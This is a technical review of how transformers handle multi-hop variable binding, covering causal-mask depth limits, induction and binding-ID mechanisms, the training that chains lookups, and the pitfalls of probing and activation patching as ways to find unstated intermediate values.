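# Why multi-hop variable-binding tasks are hard for transformers: values the input never states

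## The task, and what the prompt leaves out

Multi-hop variable binding is the task of working out what a name stands for when a text connects the name to its value only through other names. Researchers use it to study transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, because it is close to the smallest task in which a network must produce a result, keep it, and use it again before it answers. A short program shows the task:

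```
k = 2
j = k
w = j
what is w?
```

The answer is 2. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on programs like this one, each with sixteen lines of assignments followed by a question. A *binding* links a name to what it stands for, such as "k is 2". A *hop* is one lookup, from a name to whatever the program assigned to it. Getting from w to the number takes three hops: w to j, j to k, and k to 2. Assignments that refer to one another in this way form a *chain*, whose length is its number of hops. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, count lines instead, so K = apple, B = K, D = B is a chain of three. The two counts agree because the line containing "apple" is included.

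A *direct answer* is one that the model gives with no written steps before it. In a chain of thought, a model can write down intermediate values such as "j is 2", but in a direct answer all the work happens inside the network.

The prompt contains the binding "k is 2" but not "j is 2". The latter is an *intermediate value*, which the model needs on the way to the answer and has to work out itself. Working backward, by replacing w with j, then j with k, and looking up the number last, avoids using "j is 2". But it requires "w is whatever k is", which the program doesn't contain either.

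### Three ways a value can be missing

The program above is a *copy chain*. Its number appears in the prompt, and only the bindings that tie it to j and w are missing, so the model only has to pick the right item, without calculating anything. The values can also be words. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a chain from Anna to Oslo to Norway. Most of the evidence on why pretrained models (models trained on large amounts of general text) lose track after a few lines comes from copy chains.

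In an *arithmetic chain*, the number itself is missing from the prompt. Given a = 5, b = a + 3, c = b, the value of c is 8, but there is no 8 in the prompt. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studies the mildest case, where a program sets b = 17 and the model has to find b + 19. The sum, 36, is not in the prompt, but it is also the answer, so the model never has to use it again. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder case. Its problems define up to 128 variables in terms of one another, with all arithmetic modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. In one problem, x7 is 20, x42 is 2, and x23 is their sum, 22. A later line multiplies x23 by x91, which is 8, to get 176, or 15 modulo 23. Neither the 22 nor the 8 is in the prompt. Arithmetic chains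 matter most for the later questions of what happens on problems larger than any in training and whether a model can learn to carry out the steps internally.

A prompt that relies on a *chain of stored facts* leaves out even the assignments. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. To reach that answer by reasoning, the model needs Texas, which the sentence does not mention. It has to recall from its weights (the numbers that training sets) that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. In a question about facts, an intermediate value like Texas is called a *bridge entity*. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to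 Sacramento.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) formalize the task in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. A fact is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, and each relation acts as a function from subjects to objects. A question with *k* hops applies *k* of these functions in turn to a starting entity *e*, r<sub>k</sub>(… r<sub>2</sub>(r<sub>1</sub>(e))), and so has *k* − 1 bridge entities. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

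A model can know each fact a prompt depends on and still struggle to complete it. In *Memory Injections*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023) describe a GPT-2 model that can complete a sentence about where the Great Barrier Reef lies, and can name it as the largest coral reef, but struggles when the sentence mentions only "the largest coral reef system in the world". They hypothesize that the model has the fact but fails to recall it at the right moment.

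Yao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of how many layers and how much training data each extra hop requires, but they studied questions about stored facts. Their results may not apply to copy chains, where the model looks up values in the prompt and doesn't have to hold a whole table of facts in its weights.

### What the network has to work with

A transformer first cuts its input into *tokens*, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. In the programs of Wu and colleagues a line such as j = k comes to four tokens: the two letters, the equals sign and the line break. Each token position starts out with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token, and this vector then passes through a stack of *layers*. Every layer reads the vector and adds something to it. The running total at a position is its *residual stream*. The standard notation comes largely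 from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and in the form that Sakarvadia and colleagues use it comes down to

$$x_p^{\ell} = x_p^{\ell-1} + a_p^{\ell} + m_p^{\ell}$$

where $x_p^{\ell}$ is the vector at position *p* after layer ℓ, $a$ is the contribution of the attention part of that layer, and $m$ is the contribution of the feed-forward part. Since layers add to the stream, whatever an early layer put there stays available to later ones unless some layer cancels it.

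*Attention* moves information between positions. Each position produces a *query vector*, which encodes what that position is looking for, a *key vector*, which encodes what it offers to be matched on, and a *value vector*, which holds the content that other positions copy when the match succeeds. (A value vector may or may not carry the value of a variable; the shared word is an accident.) *Multi-Token Attention* (2025) sets out the usual formula. Position *p* gives position *s* the weight

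$$A_{ps} = \operatorname{softmax}_{s \le p}\left(\frac{Q_p \cdot K_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

and then takes in the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that add up to one, and *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. A layer runs several of these operations side by side, and each is an *attention head*. The *feed-forward part* comes afterwards and works on one position at a time, with no exchange between positions. In the small model of Exoo and colleagues this is where the adding happens: a simple classifier could read the sum off the model's vectors after the last feed-forward part, and could not do so before it.

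The condition *s* ≤ *p* in the formula is the *causal mask*, which lets a position draw on itself and earlier positions but not on later ones. In the line j = k, the token j comes before k, so nothing at j's position can depend on what j is assigned. The first position that can encode "j is 2" is the k on the right-hand side, and Wu and colleagues looked for this information at the right-hand sides. Because the question comes last, the computation at each assignment line also cannot depend on whether that line's variable is needed for the answer.

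The answer comes from the last position after the last layer. A 12-layer model therefore computes a direct answer in 12 layers, whether the chain has one hop or forty. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) bases a theory on this limit. Within one pass through the network, each position takes input only from the layer below, so information can move between positions at most once per layer. A longer prompt adds positions, which the network processes in parallel, but no layers. The model can do more sequential work only by writing a token and taking it back in as input. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, also treats layer depth as the main bottleneck for reasoning without written steps.

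This is a theoretical limit, and it doesn't determine how many hops a given number of layers can handle. Pretrained models seem to fall well below it, because Jin and colleagues found that these models use little of their depth to follow references.

### What a score means

A score in these tests means little without the *chance level*, the score that guessing would earn. Jin and colleagues put several chains in each program. Their more lenient measure requires only that the model rank the right chain's starting word above those of the other chains, so chance is 50% with two chains and 33% with three. Their stricter measure requires the right word to rank first in the whole vocabulary. Chance would be close to zero for a model guessing from the whole vocabulary, but a model that has learned only to name one of the two nouns in the prompt would still score 50%. In the programs of Wu and colleagues,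 the answer is a single digit, and a model that had learned only to output digits scored about 12%.

Jin and colleagues also summarize a model's performance by its *reach*, the longest chain it follows with at least 80% accuracy. They interpolate between the lengths they tested, so reach can be a fraction, such as 2.2 lines. A model can score 80% partly by guessing. With two chains, it needs to follow only 60% of programs correctly if it guesses at random on the rest; with three chains, it needs to follow 70%. Other groups use different thresholds. *SanSi* (2026), which tests a looped transformer (one that applies the same block of layers several times before it answers), requires 75% at every length up to the one in question. Figures from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

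The four-line program at the start would make a bad test because it contains only one number, and a model could answer correctly by copying it without following any hops. Adding a *distractor chain* fixes this. It is a set of assignments that doesn't affect the answer, such as m = 7 and p = m. In the programs of Wu and colleagues, some distractors are separate chains and others branch off the chain being queried, as b = j would here. Branches make that chain harder to trace, but they lead to the same number, so only a separate chain adds a wrong number that the model could give as its answer.

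Chain lengths need balancing as well. If the question usually concerned the longest chain in the program, a model could report that chain's number while ignoring which variable the question names. Jin and colleagues avoid this by giving every chain in a program the same length and choosing the queried chain at random. In the *SanSi* tests, every item that needs *k* steps also contains *k* irrelevant ones. Wu and colleagues balanced their data so that questions of one, two, three and four hops were equally common. This also makes the average score less misleading, since a model that cannot manage a second hop can still score high on a test made up mostly of one-hop questions.

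Even carefully designed tasks can let a model beat chance without following the chains. In Wu and colleagues' programs, the numbers at the start of long chains tended to appear in the first lines. For a long stretch of training, their model had not yet learned to follow chains in general, but it scored 56%, far above chance, largely by answering with the number on line one or line two.

When a question relies on stored facts, a model may repeat a sentence from its training data, such as one that mentions Dallas, its state and Austin, instead of combining the facts. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of such a shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku, alongside a route that goes through Texas. Yao and colleagues guard against it by inventing people and their relations, training the model on every individual fact, and testing it on held-out combinations.

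### Compute, store, find

In the earlier arithmetic chain, a = 5, b = a + 3, c = b, the task is to find c. The network has to bring the 5 to a position on b's line, add 3 to it there, and store the resulting 8. An ordinary computer would write the 8 into memory at the address for b, but a transformer has no such addresses and can only store it in the residual stream at some position.

The third requirement is most often overlooked. The line c = b supplies only a name, so its query vector can match only keys that encode b. If the key vector at the position holding the 8 does not encode b, the lookup misses the 8 even though it is in the network. Timing also matters, because a lookup in the fifth layer can find only what the first four layers have put in place. When the chain continues, each lookup must start from the result of the previous one. Cheng and colleagues write this as $y_1 = R_1(q_1)$,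 $y_2 = R_2(y_1)$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two lookups and $q_1$ is the original query. If both lookups started from $q_1$, they would not get from Anna to Norway.

Altabaa and colleagues traced a looped transformer that meets all three requirements. They trained it with direct feedback on the variables' values at every pass, so it is better evidence of what the architecture can do than of what ordinary training produces. In the equation x7 + x42 → x23, first-layer attention copies the names x7 and x42 to the position of x23. Second-layer attention uses those names to fetch their values, 20 and 2, from the ends of earlier equations. The feed-forward part adds them, and the result, 22, stays at the position of x23, where attention can find it by name when the model processes later equations.

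Writing the equation as a + 3 = b helps because the new name comes last, so the first position that can draw on the whole equation also carries the name. In b = a + 3, the name comes first, and the causal mask prevents its position from attending to the rest of the equation. If a is 5, the model can only compute the 8 at a later position, and some layer has to carry the name b forward to that position before the model can look up the value from a later line.

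## How one lookup feeds the next

### A single lookup

Suppose a text contains *Anna Oslo* and later mentions *Anna* again. To predict *Oslo*, a model has to copy the word right after the matching one, so a search for "Anna" has to land on *Oslo*. Cheng and colleagues break the solution into three operations, called carrying, matching and copying. In carrying, an early layer copies "Anna" into the residual stream at the position of *Oslo*. A later layer builds the key vector for that position from the stream, so the key encodes "Anna". In matching, the query vector of the later *Anna* scores highest against this key. Copying then brings the value vector at *Oslo* to the end of the text. Researchers call this arrangement an induction circuit.

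As a function of the query vector *Q*, one lookup is

$$R(Q) = \sum_{j} \alpha(Q, K_j)\, V_j$$

where α is the softmax attention weight from the previous section and *j* runs over the positions that the causal mask allows. The formula puts no condition on what a key encodes. That depends on what earlier layers have carried to position *j*, which Cheng and colleagues write as

$$K_j = \phi(x_j, x_{j-1}, \ldots, x_{j-r})$$

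The number *r* is how many tokens back the key reaches. *Anna Oslo* needs *r* = 1. A program line such as a = 5 needs *r* = 2, because the token just before the 5 is an equals sign, which every line has.

To test whether the key does this work, Cheng and colleagues disrupted the carrying step and then put back a single undamaged vector. They measured how far the score (the *logit*) of the right answer stood above that of a wrong one. In the released model Qwen3.5-4B the damage cost 1.44 points, and restoring the key at the value's position won back 1.42 of them, or 98%. Restoring the value vector there won back 0.03, and restoring the query vector 0.01. The recovery was 99% in a hybrid model of 79 million parameters and 83% in one of 318 million. (A hybrid mixes ordinary attention layers with layers that are recurrent or see only a short window, which makes the carrying easier to isolate.)

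Another test used sentences like *Anna chose Oslo* and *Ben chose Rome*, which resemble lines of a program. When the name lay outside the window a small model used to build its keys, the model was right about 49% of the time, no better than guessing between the two records that matched the rest of the question. When the name was inside the window, the model was right every time.

Models can rely on different attention heads for this. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, disabled groups of heads in three models, each with about a billion active parameters, and tested them on four tasks. One task gave sentences of the form "X lives in Y" and asked for a person's city. In OLMoE, disabling the heads that attend to the previous token hurt performance on this task the most. No two of the twelve combinations of model and task had the same most important group of heads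 with an effect of similar size.

### The next lookup has to wait

To get from Anna to Norway, the model uses the result of the first lookup as the input to the second: $y_1 = R(q_1)$ and $y_2 = R(y_1)$, where $q_1$ is the query for "Anna" and $y_1$ is "Oslo". The first lookup adds "Oslo" to the residual stream at the last position, and the next layer can build a query from it. The layer that fetched "Oslo" can't do this, because a layer computes all its queries before any of its heads copies anything.

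Adding more heads to the same layer doesn't help. Head *h* forms its query as $W_h x$, where *x* is the stream at the last position and $W_h$ is the head's own matrix. Eighty heads form eighty different queries, but they compute all of them from an *x* that encodes "Anna" and not "Oslo", while the key at *Norway* encodes "Oslo". Cheng and colleagues trained a model whose two lookups both started from the original query. It found the first link every time, but on new two-link chains it picked the right one of two possible endings only 51% of the time, about chance.

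One trained network shows how a lookup can depend on an earlier one. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer with one head per layer on strings in which each number gives how many places to step back, and the path ends at a letter. In one string, the last token was a 2. In two successive layers, its position attended to the right place, two tokens back, but copied nothing because no letter was there yet. Once an earlier hop had copied the letter "n" there, the next layer copied it to the last position.

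### A chain by hand

A program might read a = 5, b = a, c = b, followed by a question about c. If an early layer has copied the name on the left of each line to the token on the right, each right-hand position holds two lists of ones and zeros, one marking the name that the line defines and the other marking the token itself.

| Position | Name (a, b, c) | Content (a, b, c, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in a = 5 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 |
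| a in b = a | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| b in c = b | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 0 |
| c in the question | 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 |

Let the key vector be the name list, the value vector the content list, and the query vector the first three entries of the content list multiplied by 10. The factor of 10 already accounts for the division by √*d*. Suppose also that we compute attention only at the question's position.

In layer 1 the query is (0, 0, 10). Its scores against the four keys are 0, 0, 10 and 0, so the line c = b receives e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 3), or 99.99%, of the attention. Without the factor of 10 it would receive only 48%, and the head would copy a mixture of the values at all four positions. Instead, the head copies (0, 1, 0, 0), which stands for b.

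This is added to the existing content, so the question's content list becomes (0, 1, 1, 0), which represents both b and c. A query built from this list would match two lines equally well. A second head has to remove the c, which it can do by attending to its own position and subtracting what it finds there. The list is then (0, 1, 0, 0).

In layer 2 the query (0, 10, 0) matches the line b = a and fetches a. In layer 3 the query (10, 0, 0) matches a = 5 and fetches the 5. Three hops have taken three layers. (If every line ran the same search as well, the question would reach the 5 in two layers, a trick known as pointer doubling.)

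The method changes if every position searches, the value vector contains only the last entry of the content list (the one for the number 5), and we drop the head that removes old content. Each line then keeps searching for the name on its right-hand side until it finds a number. In layer 1, the line b = a finds the 5. The line c = b also finds b's line in layer 1, but that line held no number when the layer began, so c = b copies a zero. It gets the 5 in layer 2, and the question gets it in layer 3.

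| | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question follows pointers** | | | | |
| question | c | b | a | 5 |
| **Lines resolve themselves** | | | | |
| line b = a | a | a, 5 | a, 5 | a, 5 |
| line c = b | b | b | b, 5 | b, 5 |
| question | c | c | c | c, 5 |

A transformer can follow the chain from the question, with each lookup returning the variable to look up next. It can also work out each variable's value at the line that assigns it. Every line then has its query from the start, but its lookup can return a number only after the line it refers to has one. Both methods need one layer per hop.

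### When the network has to work the value out

Now let the second line be b = a + 3. The sum has to wait for the line's last token, the 3, so an early layer brings the name b there from four tokens back and the reference a from two tokens back. The next layer's attention uses a to fetch the 5. The feed-forward part of that layer then has a 5 and a 3 at one position, and can add them with a unit such as

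$$h = \max(0,\; f_5 + t_3 - 1)$$

where $f_5$ is 1 if the fetched number is 5 and $t_3$ is 1 if the token itself is 3. The unit is active only when both are 1, and its output weights write an 8 into the stream. A table of all sums of two digits takes a hundred such units. Since the feed-forward part belongs to the layer that fetched the 5, the addition costs no extra layer.

The position now holds its own 3, the 5 it fetched and the 8 it computed. If all three were stored in the same direction, a lookup of b would copy a mixture of them, so the network has to write the 8 in a separate direction and later lookups have to copy only from that one. The key at this position uses the name b that the early layer brought, so a lookup of b matches this position rather than the b at the start of the line, which has no result to copy.

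Large models can keep several pieces of information separate at a single token. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters in a row and trained probes, simple classifiers that read information off a model's internal vectors. Tokens describing one character also encoded the previous character's trait, and the two traits lay in nearly unrelated directions. But to answer questions such as "Is anyone in the story tall?", the model used only the direction for the character being described, although the other direction also held the answer. A probe can therefore find a result in the residual stream that no lookup uses.

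Following pointers from the question is harder when the lines contain arithmetic. If the lines are b = a + 3 and c = b × 2, the question's position collects "times 2" and then "plus 3" before it finds a. It has to combine them into 2a + 6 and keep the 2 and the 6 until it finds that a is 5. A network that resolves each line in place, like the looped transformer of Altabaa and colleagues, avoids this because every line ends up with a finished number.

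### Backward from the question, or line by line

Resolving each line as the model reads it doesn't give the model more layers to work with, even though the work starts long before the question. The line c = b passes through the same stack of layers as the question, and its second layer can use only what the first layer left on b's line. Once the lines are resolved, the model can find the value of any variable in the program with one lookup, but it may have resolved lines that the answer doesn't need.

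The causal mask breaks the line-by-line method, but not the backward search, when a program uses names before defining them. Suppose the program is c = b, b = a, a = 5. The question comes last and can attend to all three lines, so the backward search works as before. In the line-by-line method, the position on c's line cannot attend to b's line in any layer. It never receives a number, so there is no value on c's line for the question to copy.

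*Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) describes the common workaround of putting the context into the prompt twice. In the second copy, b = a comes after the first copy of a = 5, so the network can resolve b to 5. But the second copy of c = b comes before b is resolved, so a network that passes on only finished numbers would need a third copy to resolve c.

Word order can create the same difficulty in questions about chains of stored facts. Yao and colleagues use questions of the form "Who is the r₂ of the r₁ of e?", in which the starting entity *e* comes last. The network therefore computes the same thing at the relation words whatever *e* is, and has to do all the hops at the last few tokens.

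Trained networks show both methods. In the number strings of Urrutia and colleagues, a position copies only a finished letter, which is the line-by-line method. They also trained a model on pairs of letters, where the second letter of a pair names the first letter of an earlier pair. In that model, a position copies whichever pair it finds, finished or not, and continues from there, which is closer to following pointers. Jin and colleagues found a mixture in pretrained models, even though their programs always define a name before using it. Information passes from line to line for two or three lines, and the model resolves another one or two references at the question.

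In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that pretrained models do almost no line-by-line work on a related task. Each story in the task describes objects being put into boxes, taken out and moved between them, then asks what one box contains. The team trained probes on CodeLlama-13B at the last token before the answer. A probe for whether an object was in the box the question asked about was right nearly 90% of the time, where chance was 50%. Probes for where every object was, regardless of the question, were right less than 30% of the time for the objects in the story, where chance was about 12%. Probes also could not read a box's updated contents from the sentences that changed them. The model gathered the information it needed once the question had named a box.

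This is weaker evidence about variable chains than it looks, because every sentence in those stories names its object. "Put the watch into Box 1" mentions the watch, whereas c = b doesn't include a value. Tang and colleagues themselves suspect that naming the objects removes the pressure to track each step.

### Tags in place of names

In the lookups so far, the key at a value's position encodes the name itself. Models have another way to mark which name goes with which value. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models such as LLaMA-30B passages in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city one of them lives in. They found that the model adds the same abstract tag, a *binding ID*, to both members of a pair. In their notation, the state at the *k*-th name *e* and at the *k*-th country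 *a* is

$$\Gamma_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where *f* encodes the word and the *binding vectors* $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ encode the tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds Bob's tag and then the country that has the same one.

Because the formula is a sum, averaging the difference between the states at the second and first countries over many passages leaves only the difference between their tags. Feng and Steinhardt used such differences to swap the two countries' tags without changing the words. Accuracy, measured against the original passage, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Swapping the two names' tags had the same effect. When they swapped both, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Adding random vectors had almost no effect.

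Later work has mostly studied what the tag encodes. According to the review in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), studies from 2024 pointed to order, with the first pair tagged "first" and the second tagged "second". *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) showed that order works well only for short lists. It tested lists of twenty groups using patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another input to see whether the output follows. In the middle of a list, order accounted for only about 20% of the model's behavior. Models also look up the name itself, as in *Anna Oslo*, and use a pointer straight to the answer's token. The pointer is necessary because the causal mask prevents a token from encoding anything that comes after it. In "Tim loves tea. Who loves tea?", the position of *Tim* cannot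 encode *tea*, so a search for "tea" has to start at *tea* and pick up a pointer back to *Tim*. A formula that mixes the three mechanisms matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Order alone scored 0.44, less than a uniform guess.

A single tag per pair is also not enough when one name has several attributes. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a grid in the model's internal states, with one cell for each combination of an entity and a relation.

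When the facts change, models appear to redirect tags and leave the stored items where they are. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) told models that Box R held a rabbit and Box S held a sock, then that the contents were swapped, and asked what was in Box R. The models kept the original contents stored and, when asked, replaced R's tag with S's and retrieved the sock from the sentence that first mentioned it. In a Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. Tang and colleagues also found that models do this work when they reach the question.

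Whether a network develops such tags depends heavily on its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". With a vocabulary of five tokens, exchanging tags changed the answer as expected in only 23% of cases. With larger vocabularies, the figure was at or near 100%. It fell to 44% when each token appeared in training only as a name or only as an attribute. A network with only feed-forward layers and no attention also reached 100%, so the variety of the data mattered more than the architecture.

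Nearly all of these experiments need only one lookup in the text, and order tags alone could not resolve a chain of lookups. In a = 5, b = a, c = b, the second assignment defines b and the third uses it. A tag for "third" leads from c to the b beside it, but getting from that b to the second assignment requires matching the two b's by name.

### Learning to pass the result on

A network with enough layers for two lookups still has to learn to use the first result as the second query. Cheng and colleagues compared several ways of training small models to do this. Each prompt held two chains of two links, and the model had to name the end of one of them, so guessing between the two ends would score 50%. The models were built from *stages*, each made of a layer that prepares keys and an attention layer that does the lookup.

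A one-stage model that saw the same table of chains throughout training memorized it, scoring 100% on those chains and 49% on new ones. When only the first link varied from prompt to prompt, the model looked up that link and recalled the second from its weights. It scored 98% without reading the second link in the prompt, and 0% once that link changed. When only the second link varied, the model learned to choose whichever ending broke the usual pairing. It could do this perfectly without reading the first link, and it scored 38% on a control designed to detect this rule.

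A model with two stages scored 98% when the chains were new in every prompt and it was trained on both the intermediate and the final value. It also scored 98% when the correct word had to score higher than every other word in the vocabulary. A second stage was not enough by itself. Two stages trained only on single lookups scored 49% on new chains, and a model trained from scratch only on final answers scored 51%.

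The researchers then tested whether the result of the first lookup served as the query for the second. They ran a prompt with the first links swapped, took the residual stream at the question's position just after the first lookup, and patched it into the original run. The answer changed to the end of the other chain in 91% of cases. The same patch at the positions of the first links had this effect in 0.4%.

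Part of their explanation for the failures is arithmetic. Let *e* be the error that the reusable circuit leaves on a training example, and let the network also store a correction *m* for that example at a cost μ. The best correction minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(e - m)^2 + \tfrac{\mu}{2} m^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \quad m = \frac{e}{1+\mu}$$

The remaining error and the training signal that would improve the circuit both shrink to μ/(1 + μ) of their original size. If memorizing is easy, say μ = 0.1, the circuit receives about 9% of the signal it would otherwise get. The network can't memorize chains that change in every prompt.

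The same difference appeared on a task much closer to variable binding, where some assignments copy the value of another variable. When trained only on final answers, models scored 51% with two stages, 42% with one stage run twice, and 38% with one stage and an extra token generated before the answer. When they were also trained on the intermediate value, all three scored at least 99%.

Ordinary text may rarely supply that training. Cheng and colleagues searched 800 passages of web text for chains that a model could complete only by two lookups, excluding any that copying, repetition or a familiar association would solve. None remained, nor did any of 42 candidates in Python code. The sample is small and the filters are strict. Jin and colleagues' pretrained models can follow chains of two or three lines, so they must have learned some of the skill from data of this kind.

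## Finding an unstated value inside a model

To find out whether a network has computed the 8 in a = 5, b = a + 3, c = b, researchers have to look at its internal vectors. They mostly do this by probing and patching.

### Probing

Suppose we want to know whether the residual stream at the 3 on b's line encodes the 8 after the fourth layer. We write ten thousand programs of this form with different numbers, run the model on each, and save the vector *h* at that position and layer. Then we train a classifier to output b's value from *h* and test it on new programs. Most researchers use a *linear probe*, which gives each possible value *s* a score and picks the highest:

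$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_s \,(w_s \cdot h + \beta_s)$$

If the probe is right far more often than chance, *h* contains enough information to work out b. But *h* might hold only the 5 and the 3, because a linear probe can do the addition itself. Suppose the two numbers are *a* and *t*, and the probe scores each candidate sum *s* as 2*s*(*a* + *t*) − *s*², which is linear in *a* and *t*. With 5 and 3, the value 8 scores 64, while 7 and 9 each score 63. This probe always picks the correct sum, even if the model never added the numbers.

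*Control tasks*, the usual safeguard, wouldn't catch the adding probe. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced these tasks, which replace the labels with random ones, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. It is low for complex probes that can learn almost any labeling. The adding probe's selectivity would be high, because a linear function of two numbers can't fit random labels.

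*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) raises a more basic objection. Researchers train the probe separately, after training the model, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information. In Bogdan and Lindsey's experiment, for example, the model ignored one of the traits that a probe could read.

### Patching

For patching, we write a second program that is the same except that a = 4, so c is 7. We run it and save the vector at the 3 on b's line after the fourth layer. Then we run the original program and overwrite its vector at that point with the saved one. If the answer changes from 8 to 7, the vector carried information that the answer depends on. Repeating this at every position and layer shows where the information travels.

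A patch only detects parts of the network that handle the difference between the two prompts (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Our two prompts differ in one number, so patching between them can't locate whatever encodes the plus sign. A patch can also miss parts that matter, because if the answer needs new information from two places, replacing one of them may change nothing. When researchers disable an attention head, a backup head sometimes takes over part of its work.

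Replacing a whole vector also leaves open which of its contents mattered. The vector at the 3 holds the 4 that the network fetched from a's line and possibly the sum, 7. If later layers ignore the sum and add 3 to the 4 themselves, the answer is still 7. To separate the two, researchers replace only the part of the vector that lies in a chosen *subspace*, a set of directions:

$$h \leftarrow h + UU^{\top}(h' - h)$$

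Here *h′* is the vector from the other run, and the columns of *U* are perpendicular directions of length one.

Partial patches can also be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a network with three hidden units, in which only the third carries the input's effect to the output. The first varies with the input but is not connected to the output, and the second is connected to the output but does not vary with the input. Patching along a direction halfway between the first two changes the output exactly as patching the third does, because the patch picks up the difference between the inputs from the first unit and writes part of it into the second.

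It is less clear how often this happens in practice. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), many kinds of intervention put models into states they don't reach on ordinary inputs. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether successful interventions depend on such states. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of them relied on neurons being active outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method on a grammar task, when they kept the method from using the directions that carry the real signal.

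Training a subspace to change the answer also tends to exaggerate the subspace's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite a single learned direction that scored 109.8% on a scale where replacing the whole vector scores 100%. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of a vector's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest of the vector has the opposite effect, and training for large effects favors such parts. They recommend reporting the effect of replacing the whole vector alongside any partial patch.

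### A small model that learns to follow chains

Wu and colleagues used both methods on their 12-layer model, which has eight attention heads in each layer and 37.8 million parameters. The team trained it from scratch on 450,000 of their 17-line programs, with chains of up to four hops, and tested it on 49,000 others. Its accuracy rose in jumps:

| Training steps | Accuracy | How the model answers |
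|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | with a digit, chosen without any system |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | mostly with the number on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | rising to over 99.9% | by following the chain, with an exception for line 1 |

In the middle phase, the model was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same phases.

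To see what the final model does, the team patched in vectors from a second program that differed only in the number at the start of the queried chain. A patch succeeded if the model then answered with the new number. In a program containing b = 8, q = b and z = q, followed by a question about z, patches worked at the right-hand side of each line, at the z in the question and at the colon after it. The program never states that q is 8, but the vector at the b in q = b carries that value, because the two programs differ only in the number.

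In the line-by-line method, the number moves from line to line in layers 6 to 9 and reaches the question's variable around layer 10. Patching one attention head at a time showed that head 5 of layer 6 mattered most for the first hop, with some help from head 7 of layer 7. For the next two hops, the important heads were head 2 of layer 7, head 3 of layer 8 and head 4 of layer 9. Three heads in layer 11 then bring the number to the last position. Head 3 of layer 8 works on both the second and third hops, so the model reuses some components for different links.

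The map is incomplete for four-hop programs because the patches stopped working after the second line of the chain, even though the model answers these programs correctly. The number may reach the answer by more than one route. If so, patching one route would leave the old number on the other.

The final model keeps the line-1 habit. When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has two or more hops, the number goes straight to the colon in the first layers, without passing along the chain. Patches at the colon at layer 2 succeeded more than 80% of the time on line-1 programs, even at the end of training. In programs much shorter or longer than those in training, accuracy fell sharply when the answer was on line 1 but stayed high when it was further down. The 99.9% accuracy therefore includes many programs that the model answers without following the chain.

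The team then looked at how a line stores its binding. They took the vectors at the right-hand sides as they entered layer 6 and trained one sparse classifier to find the line's number and another to find the variable on its left. The classifiers used 10 directions for numbers and 26 for names. Swapping only the number directions between two programs had the intended effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%. Information about the name has therefore moved from the left of the line to the right, where a later lookup needs it. Because the team chose the directions for what they encode and not for how much they change the output, the inflation that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe should not affect these results. But the number classifier was trained on numbers written in the program, so the evidence for unstated values comes from the whole-vector patches.

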